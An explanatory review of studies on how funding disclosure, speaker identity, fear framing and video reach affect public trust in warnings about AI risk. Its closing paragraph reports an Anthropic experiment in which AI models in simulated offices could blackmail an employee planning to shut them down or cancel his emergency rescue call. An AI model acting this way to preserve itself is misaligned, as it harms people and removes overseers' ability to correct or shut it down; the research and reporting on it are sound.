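Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, put a tighter limit on how much disclosing funding lowers credibility. They sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug, and 393 gave usable answers. The trial scored 4.64 out of 10 for credibility when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval rules out a loss of more than about half a point. The psychiatrists nonetheless strongly agreed (8.0 out of 10 on average) that drug companies can influence study results.

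They may not have noticed the disclosure, or not thought to apply their general suspicion to this particular trial. They may also have assumed that a company had paid for any trial of a new drug, and so learned nothing new from the disclosure. Similarly, viewers learn little from an online creator's sponsorship notice if they already assume that somebody pays for most videos, but they may learn a lot if they thought the creator was independent.

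The trial's result affected its credibility much more than its funder did. Psychiatrists rated its credibility 5.10 when the new drug worked no better than an existing one and had important side effects, but only 4.29 when the drug was a clear success. They may have found such a good result hard to believe.

This experiment also indirectly tests whether statements against interest gain extra credibility. The advantage of bad news was the same with and without the disclosure that a company had paid for the trial (p = 0.99 for the difference), even though a company presumably doesn't want to report that a new drug is disappointing. Many psychiatrists may have missed the disclosure, since it had no detectable effect on anything else. An audience that overlooks a speaker's interests can't give the speaker credit for acting against them, so an AI executive who warns about the company's own product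 may need to make it obvious that the warning goes against the company's interests.

### Funding and lay audiences

Lay readers are less able than doctors to judge a trial's methods, so they might rely more on who paid for it. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* summarises experiments in which disclosed industry funding lowered the perceived quality of research and trust in the researchers. Larger financial conflicts lowered trust further. But these doubts did not make patients much less willing to enrol in clinical trials.

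The evidence on lay readers is inconsistent, though. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, a review of disclosure practices, cites a small study in which disclosing a financial conflict hardly changed how lay people interpreted research.

People also differ in how they view industry. In the experiment on choosing an adviser, Sonmez and colleagues found that participants were 9 percentage points more likely to pick a university scientist than a government one. They trusted industry scientists less to care about the public's interests. But Republicans tended to prefer industry scientists, while Democrats preferred university scientists. The employer affected participants' choices less when they also saw each scientist's party. So an industry job will not hurt an AI researcher's credibility equally with every audience, and listeners may give it less weight if they also know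 the researcher's politics.

### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosure helps listeners only if they discount what the speaker says by about the right amount and the speaker does not become more biased in response. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* raises the possibility that researchers who disclose a conflict then present their work in a more biased way, to make up for the discounting they expect from readers.

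Disclosing an interest could leave a listener worse off if the adviser then exaggerates more. Suppose the honest estimate of some risk is 100, and an adviser with a hidden interest says 110. If the adviser discloses the interest but raises the estimate to 125, a listener who subtracts 10 ends up at 115, which is further from the honest estimate than 110. Similarly, a creator could name a sponsor at the start of a video and then feel free to leave out the other side.

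Disclosure can also make a speaker seem more trustworthy. According to The Incidental Economist, some studies have found that patients trust their doctors more after the doctors disclose financial interests. Patients may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty, reasoning that a doctor with something to hide would not have mentioned the money. But disclosure doesn't make the doctor's advice any less biased.

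The experiments on doctors compared a disclosed funder with no mention of one. But if a creator doesn't name a sponsor, viewers may find out anyway. The relevant comparison for creators is therefore between viewers who learn about the money from the creator and viewers who learn about it later from a critic. Disclosure that immediately reduces trust somewhat could still be the safer choice if later discovery would reduce it much more.

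### Admitting values and uncertainty

Speakers can admit to possible sources of bias other than money, such as their values. *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which scientists who acknowledged their values seemed less credible to the public, but reactions depended on whether participants shared those values, whether the scientists' conclusions fitted those values, and whether the scientists were describing evidence or recommending a policy.

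Someone who warns about AI often can't avoid value judgments, because the case for acting on a small chance of extinction depends partly on how much weight one gives future generations. A speaker who states their view on this openly could lose some listeners who don't share it. The same paper points out that scientists may have an ethical duty to be open about their values even if it makes them less credible.

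Speakers can be candid about the evidence as well as about themselves, by admitting uncertainty. In the Dutch gardening experiment, the advocating professor conceded that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate precisely, and he still seemed slightly more credible than his neutral counterpart. But van Sebille and colleagues added this admission together with personal remarks and recommendations, so the admission could have lowered his credibility while the other changes raised it.

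The professor also admitted only a modest doubt, about how large an effect would be rather than whether it existed. An AI researcher who gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is admitting that it will probably not happen. Some listeners may take that as honesty and others as a reason to stop worrying, so researchers would need to measure trust in the speaker separately from concern about AI.

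### Audiences who already know the speaker

Dr Wilson and the gardening professor were strangers to their readers, who judged them on a single text. By contrast, many people who hear about AI from an online creator have watched that person for years. They feel that they know the creator, a one-sided attachment that psychologists call a parasocial relationship.

Regular viewers have seen many of a creator's earlier claims and perhaps checked a few, so a single sponsorship notice should change their opinion less than a stranger's. But they may also feel betrayed if they believed the creator would never take money to promote a cause. Patients who trust their doctors more after a disclosure are probably a closer parallel to these viewers than psychiatrists reading about an unfamiliar company, although patients can question their doctors in person.

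Viewers' expectations of a creator may matter more than how long they have watched. Anna Rabinovich and colleagues led some people to believe that climate scientists mainly want to inform the public, and others to believe that they mainly want to persuade it. According to Beall and colleagues, people trusted the scientists more when the message matched the aim they expected. This suggests that a science educator who suddenly urges viewers to lobby for AI regulation may lose more trust than a campaigner who says the same thing every week. The educator could reduce the mismatch by telling viewers at the start that the video will take a side.

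Regular viewers also know more about how a creator behaves. According to van Sebille and colleagues, Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found that climate scientists with large carbon footprints seemed much less credible, and that people were less willing to save energy or support the policies those scientists recommended. In this case, doubts about the speaker did spread to the message. People can similarly accuse a company leader of hypocrisy for warning about AI while racing to build it, and they might say the same of a creator who uses AI tools to make alarming videos about AI. The comparison is imperfect because a leader can argue that careful companies need to be at the frontier, whereas a climate scientist has fewer such excuses for flying often.

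These experiments don't show how trust changes over months of watching a creator. The Dutch researchers did not follow their readers after the survey. They suggest that one article would have little lasting effect but that repeated advocacy by many scientists might have more. A creator's audience also changes over time. If viewers who dislike a series of sponsored warnings stop watching, the creator's average rating among the remaining viewers could rise even if the series reduced trust among those who first saw it.

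## Experiments that change how AI risk is described

Campaigners can do little about what audiences think of their employers or funders, but they can choose which dangers to stress and in what tone. Researchers call this framing. People who warn about AI disagree about whether to mention human extinction and, if so, how frightening to be. Several recent experiments have tested different descriptions of AI risk, and most did not name a speaker.

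### Threat and remedy

A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm people will suffer if they ignore its advice, such as a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet. According to the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992, frightened readers tend to take the recommended action if they believe that it would work and that they could carry it out. Otherwise, they tend to deal with the fear instead of the danger, for instance by avoiding or disparaging the message.

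*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people, mostly from health research. People who received a more frightening message moved further towards its recommendation than comparison groups did, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average was 0.43 when the message assured readers that the remedy works or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not. Frightening messages without this assurance were therefore less persuasive on average, but they did not backfire. The two kinds of message came from different studies, so some of the gap may reflect their topics or audiences.

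Messages that asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, had about twice the effect of messages that asked for a repeated one, such as exercising. By analogy, a warning about AI may be more likely to persuade someone to sign a petition than to campaign for years.

People who read a health warning can usually act on it themselves, but nobody can individually protect themselves from extinction by AI. The remedy would be a law or an agreement between countries, so a frightened reader has to believe that governments would act and that the rules would work. Most Americans in Pew's latest survey lacked that confidence in their government.

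Health researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which critics argue that fear makes people defensive and helps only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. The only reviewed study that measured behaviour found that people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

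### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss AI's present risks instead, according to *Big bang, low bar*. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives draw concern away from present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

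A control group saw no headlines. The other participants saw five headlines with opening lines, about either existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups.

The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-values allow for the large number of hypotheses.

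| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
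| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7 per cent of the five-point scale's range. In February they also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in May, when people thought those harms would have less impact. That drop fell just short of statistical significance and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger.

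These results support the claim that warnings of extinction do not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which is slightly weaker than the claim in the paper's title. Hoes was similarly careful in a university statement that appears in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

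Participants rated each kind of harm separately, so they could worry more about both. But newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time, so attention to one danger can reduce attention to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers this wider kind of distraction and finds little support for it, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. Still, present harms might have received even more attention without that talk.

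### Fear, hope and support for regulation

A master's student at the University of Oxford compared articles with different tones in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read nothing, and three groups each read an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first article covered only the risks. The second was more hopeful and stressed promising efforts to reduce the risks. The third moved from fear to hope.

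The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9 per cent rated the existential risk from AI at 7 out of 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI significantly above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. People who felt more afraid supported regulation more, as did people who thought it would work. The hopeful article seems to have gained support by strengthening the belief that regulation would work, much as Witte's theory would predict.

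The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive. That makes sense if readers see a pause as an emergency measure, since good news about safety work makes an emergency seem less likely. The fearful and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them.

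The student wrote one article for each tone, and the hopeful one included information about remedies that the fearful one left out, so the experiment can't separate the effects of tone and content. The links between emotions and policy views are also only correlations. The student warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

### Vivid stories and human-like wording

Fear depends partly on whether people can picture the harm. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises an honours thesis in which Tabi Ward tested this. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim, and others used statistics to show the problem's scale. Both kinds raised concern about AI, but the stories about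 one victim raised it significantly more. The most compelling story was about an invented victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, so writers can use this approach even for a harm that has not happened. A commenter on the summary objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also learn something true.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI system to write stories about their own lives. The system used details about each participant to begin a story, then suggested continuations as the participant wrote. The stories dealt with cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, so the results apply to AI risk only by analogy.

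The co-writers felt that the risk was closer to their own lives than people who read a ready-made story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. In the same comparison, their policy views moved by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Compared with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, their views on science funding moved by only 0.10, which could be chance. Making a risk feel personal therefore does not reliably change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the system and had an interest in its success, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported the weak result.

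Word choice seems to matter less than the subject. Critics of AI coverage object to human-like descriptions, such as saying that nobody understands how models "think", because these may lead readers to overestimate the technology. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plainer language. Readers' views changed by about the same amount with either wording. For the two technologies combined, the data favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

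Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, including a comparison of AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was 37. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the question most closely related to extinction.

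The finding about society is the more solid of the two. The questions about testing and loss of control differed before and after the reading and came in a fixed order, so some of the apparent change in confidence may come from the questions. Hou and colleagues also compared these 97 people's answers only with their own earlier ones. They included the group mainly to check that a single reading session could change views at all.

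### Messages that people say would make them act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is the wrong theme for a mass movement. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI risk, and the others for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take existential risk seriously, and hope that people worried about jobs and children will demand rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, that also make a catastrophe less likely.

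A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 US adults, with three messages for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

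This method produces relative scores, so one theme has to come last. For example, if messages about jobs led 10 in every 100 people to sign a petition and messages about extinction led 8, extinction could still come last despite working nearly as well. Without a control group, the test can't show whether the extinction messages motivated anyone or put anyone off. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can pull down a theme's average. That happened to mental health, where people disliked a line about an AI therapist.

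Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these obstacles affect warnings about AI.

The first reason comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from that theory about when mentioning death should help or hurt a fear appeal, and found support for none of them. There was weak evidence for the theory among studies that measured the effect on the same day, where messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the others, but the difference was not significant.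 Both averages were positive, so mentioning death may weaken a warning, but it does not generally seem to make people reject the advice.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, amid news of suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are weak evidence about mobilisation, because people can search for a subject without acting on it and act without searching. These data also predate Coxon's warning of September 2026, which was widely viewed and makes it harder to argue that the public ignores the subject.

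### Focus groups with conservatives and liberals

Engagious tested focus-group scripts that began with familiar present-day problems, such as job losses and harm to children, then moved on to future catastrophic risks and ended with specific rules. The firm expected the credibility it gained from the familiar problems to carry over to the catastrophic risks. In the first round, however, those risks came across as fearmongering. Participants found them plausible in the second round, after the script added a real incident.

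Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Campaigners who want only these rules may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is possible.

The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *Terminator*. The firm thinks this gave them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that such comparisons make the danger seem like entertainment. The focus groups can't show who is right, because the second script differed from the first in several ways.

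Focus groups also can't show how many people would respond as the participants did. Participants hear one another's opinions, and there are too few of them, chosen without random selection, to represent conservatives or liberals in general. Engagious does not report how many took part. The sessions are more useful for finding wording to test in an experiment. For example, the argument that AI makes people "dumber" failed because users did not think it applied to them, while the claim that it is "dehumanizing" did much better.

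The firm also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. A well-funded opponent might write a more convincing script.

### The dispute over extinction messages

Critics make two different complaints about extinction messages. The Nature editorial says they draw attention away from present harms, which assumes that the messages influence people. Trippenbach and colleagues say the messages influence too few people to build a movement. Hoes and Gilardi provide evidence against the first complaint, at least for individual readers, but did not set out to test the second. The table shows how much the studies differ in what they measured.

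| Study | Who ran it, and their interest in the result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Political scientists in Zurich with no obvious stake | What people think AI can do, and how likely and serious the harms are |
| Oxford experiment | A master's student with funding from Lightspeed Grants, which has ties to the AI safety community | Perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause, intention to read or talk about AI, credibility of the article |
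| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | An honours student and colleagues, who wrote it up as advice for people communicating AI risks | Concern about AI and vividness of the story |
| Hou and colleagues | Academics in New York and Boston with public funding and no obvious stake | Changes in views of AI after reading |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Campaign and policy professionals who favour a change of message | Which messages people say would make them act |
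| Engagious | A message-testing firm, which benefits from finding messages that work | Reactions on a dial and in discussion |

Messages about jobs can be more motivating than messages about extinction, but that doesn't make extinction messages useless. A headline about extinction can also make someone more worried without leading them to act, and none of these studies reports an effect on behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but their article gives no result for it.

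A better test would randomly assign people to see a message about extinction, a message about jobs or no message, then invite them to sign a real petition and check weeks later whether they had done anything else. It would need more than one petition, because campaigners want different things. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a movement to protect children might win age limits for chatbots and then lose momentum. That would be a success for campaigners who care mainly about children, but of little use to those who want to stop companies from building superhuman AI.

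### Whether alarming language costs credibility

Of the studies in the table, only the Oxford experiment reports how credible readers found a message. Readers rated the fearful article as less credible than the others, and people who found an article less credible tended to see less risk. Even so, the fearful article raised perceived risk most, so its emotional effect apparently outweighed the loss of credibility. Readers may have rated it less credible because it left out efforts to reduce the risk, rather than because it sounded alarmed.

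The student measured the credibility of the article, which can differ from the credibility of a person. A reader might trust a scientist but think she exaggerated in one article, or find the article convincing but suspect her motives. The "fearmongering" reaction in the focus groups is closer to a judgement of the speaker, since it is an accusation about intent. But Engagious reports it as an impression and doesn't give a count of how many people felt that way.

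An older theory of fear appeals predicts that people will disparage a message if it frightens them too much. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether high fear persuades less than moderate fear, using the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison. The difference was −0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The extra fear brought no detectable benefit, although the data are consistent with a modest gain or loss. If alarming language reduces a speaker's credibility at all, going beyond moderate fear may do more harm than good.

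The harm from an alarming tone may also appear only later. A speaker who sounds equally alarmed about every new AI model gives listeners no way to tell which ones are dangerous, so they have good reason to pay less attention to the next warning. Single-session experiments can't detect this. Researchers would have to write calm and alarming versions of the same facts, attribute both to the same named person, ask participants to rate that person's knowledge and objectivity, and show participants a second warning from that person weeks later. They would also have to keep the claim constant, since the statement that AI could kill everyone is alarming however calmly someone makes it.

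## Measuring belief and reach after real talks, articles and videos

Outside experiments, people encounter warnings about AI in lectures, newspapers and video feeds, and can usually tell who is giving them. A few researchers have asked people for their opinions before and after hearing or reading such warnings. Campaigners and funders more often count views, which are easy to collect but measure only whether a message reached someone.

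### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that warns of extinction by AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes talking with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and 13 minutes taking audience questions. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand and asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human goals than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

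*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on anonymous surveys of the roughly 180 people who attended a public event. The surveys drew 129 responses before the event and 113 after it, and the analysis covers the 89 people who completed both. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints to calculate averages.

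The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, a shift of only one answer range. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. People new to the subject changed their estimates the most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
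|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so having less room to move up doesn't explain why most experts' estimates stayed the same. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard Soares's arguments before, and if so, the talk gave them little reason to change their minds. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, so the group's average is very weak evidence about experts in general. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, and those who had just learned a lot might have rated it lower as a result, which could explain part of the pattern.

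People also became more confident in their estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose most, by 0.80, among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. But an hour with a fluent advocate can also leave newcomers more confident than they should be about a question on which experts disagree widely.

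### Other explanations for the shift

The study had no control group, though outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds in an hour. A demand effect is more plausible, because everyone in the room knew what the speaker hoped they would conclude. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity only reduces this pressure. They report that the data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting model than if upward and downward moves were equally likely. That ratio depends only on how many people moved up (29) and down (6), so it would be the same even if all 29 had moved out of politeness.

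Researchers can reduce the problem by using measures whose purpose is harder to guess. Hou and colleagues had people describe a pictured conversation between a human and a chatbot, before and after they read about AI. Those who read about its dangers used more human-like language for the chatbot afterwards. Few participants would have guessed that the researchers wanted this result, but word choice doesn't measure belief in the danger.

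Some of the shift may also be due to dropout, since 40 people answered only the first survey and unpersuaded attendees may have been quicker to leave. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed with the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with 70 per cent of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Agreement rose to 96 per cent after the talk, a difference of two or three people. The audience's starting estimate of the risk was also far above the 16.2 per cent average among AI researchers in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development. A more sceptical audience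 might not have changed its views at all, or might have changed them more because it had more room to.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious stake in the result. The paper reports the experts' unflattering reaction, but he and his co-author might have been less keen to write up a talk that changed nobody's mind. Their survey did not ask what attendees thought of Soares's knowledge or motives, so it can't show whether the people who trusted him were the ones he persuaded.

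### The Existential Risk Observatory's first study

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of such risks, had used the same before-and-after method in December 2022. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Everyone in a survey saw the same article or video, and one video was by the YouTube entertainer PewDiePie. According to *Paper Summary*, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

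Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. The Observatory counted people as more aware if AI appeared or moved up in their second list, and on average 40 per cent met that test. But it classed anyone who moved AI down as unaffected. If people answered inconsistently, some would move AI up and others down, and this measure would count only those who moved it up.

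On average, videos raised awareness by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did, even though participants generally considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels. One of the three videos came from CNN, so this isn't a clean comparison between mainstream media and YouTube channels.

That CNN clip, about Stephen Hawking's warning, did especially well. Geoffrey Miller commented on the summary that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Jakub Kraus replied that most of the clip is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. Kraus thought Barrat's smooth delivery might explain the clip's success. One video and one article are too little evidence to rule out either explanation.

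The Existential Risk Observatory has since become wary of asking for probabilities. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that many people would give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk at all. The Observatory prefers to count how many Americans name AI unprompted among their three most likely causes of extinction, though it calls this method rough. That share was 7 per cent in December 2022 and 24 per cent three years later, and its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports 34 per cent in a further survey in 2026. Because of this trend, researchers who surveyed an audience again a year after a talk would probably find that awareness had risen even if the talk had no lasting effect, so they would need a control group to tell the difference.

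### Trust in an outlet and the size of its effect

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item, and asked whether they trusted the outlet. The table includes a new measure, concern about AI on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Trusted the outlet | Became more aware | Rise in average extinction estimate (points) | Rise in concern |
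|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | over 80% | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | over 80% | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | over 80% | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Yudkowsky | over 80% | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | not given separately | not given | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | 62% | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 55% | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets have more influence. Awareness and concern fit that conclusion, but the extinction estimates don't fit it well. The Fox News video raised them about as much as The Economist did, and Time published both the most effective item and one of the two least effective. Two articles under the same masthead had very different effects, so what they said, or who wrote them, must have mattered as well. (Otto Barten, who wrote one of the weakest performers, founded the Observatory.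 It deserves some credit for reporting that.)

The samples are also small. The gap in awareness between The Economist and Fox News is about 11 people, and among 21 possible pairs of items, chance could easily produce one gap that large. Participants came from Prolific, whose members lean liberal, so a more conservative sample might have ranked the outlets differently. Each outlet also had its own text, and nobody read the Economist article under a Fox News logo, which would have shown how much the logo itself affected the results.

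### Counting minutes of video

Before-and-after surveys need willing participants, whereas video platforms record viewing automatically. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, used such records to estimate what donors get for their money when they fund videos about AI risk. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × message fidelity × message alignment

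Audience quality is 1 for the average person in the world and higher for viewers with more influence or resources. Message fidelity covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety, scores 1. Message alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the scorer wants people to hear. Abramovitch and Chen divide the total by the cost of the videos, including the creator's unpaid time. They found that good channels deliver 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while they estimate that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

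*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence, shows how the calculation works. A commenter, William Kiely, assumed that viewers watched a third of it on average, which gives 507,000 views × 27 minutes × ⅓, or about 4.56 million minutes. He did not know what the film had cost, so he used the $20,000 prize it had won. The result is 228 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality.

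The adjustment can change the result greatly. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, scored his own YouTube channel at 6 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 1 for alignment, for a combined factor of 2.7. Abramovitch had given the same channel 0.2. As an illustration, applying Trazzi's factor to the film gives 616 adjusted minutes per dollar, while applying Abramovitch's gives 46.

Miles disputed even the basic figures, writing that the estimate overstated his funding and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that his work was 12.5 to 14.8 times as cost-effective as Abramovitch and Chen had estimated. Chen replied that their cost figure was meant to include income Miles had given up. Abramovitch complained that creators generally wanted the analysis done in whatever way gave them better numbers. The evaluators had interests too. Chen works at Manifund,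 a charitable funding platform. In the version published in its newsletter, he wrote that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might start a fellowship for creators.

### Reach, action and belief

The formula doesn't measure whether viewers trusted the speaker or changed their minds. Abramovitch scored fidelity by watching the videos himself, not by testing what viewers had understood. Alignment depends on the scorer's values, so someone who wants faster AI development could give −1 to a video that Abramovitch would score near 1. The formula also has no separate term for accuracy. The closest thing to evidence of persuasion is that three people told Abramovitch they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, but their accounts leave out viewers who were unmoved.

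A commenter called lilly compared counting viewer minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Jeff Kaufman objected that not all minutes are equally valuable. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, even though the hour-long option adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch answered that people rarely act on a very short clip.

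Who ranks first depends largely on the unit used. When Michael Dickens recalculated the figures as views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, the runner-up had 36 and Miles had 7. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which runs the channel AI in Context, has tried to compare an hour of video with an hour spent reading its website. It thinks the video hour could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of the reading hour, a hundredfold range.

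In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposes measuring a video's impact by the actions viewers take. He describes a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that was entirely about emailing politicians and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration on a much bigger channel, Rational Animations, drew 1.4 million views but, from what Trazzi heard from the people involved, far fewer emails. However, an email doesn't show that the video changed anyone's mind, because the people most likely to send one were already worried. The Rational Animations video might have changed more minds without giving viewers much to do about it.

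Commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, Barten offered a figure that does include belief. He wrote that the Observatory's work in traditional media had lastingly persuaded about 1.8 million people, 22 per cent of those it reached. The percentage comes from surveys of paid participants, and the audience figures come mostly from newspaper circulation. People who buy a newspaper may not read the article, and Barten himself suspects that the audience figures are too high. If only a tenth of the assumed readers saw the article, the same persuasion rate would mean that it had persuaded about 180,000 people.

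### From "blackmail" to "murder"

The reach of one Drew Spartz video appears to have depended on its title. The video covered an experiment in which Anthropic placed 16 AI models from several companies in simulated offices. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an employee who planned to shut it down. In a more extreme one, the employee was trapped in a server room with rising heat and falling oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. By Spartz's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the video reached 10 million views after "murder" replaced "blackmail" in the title.

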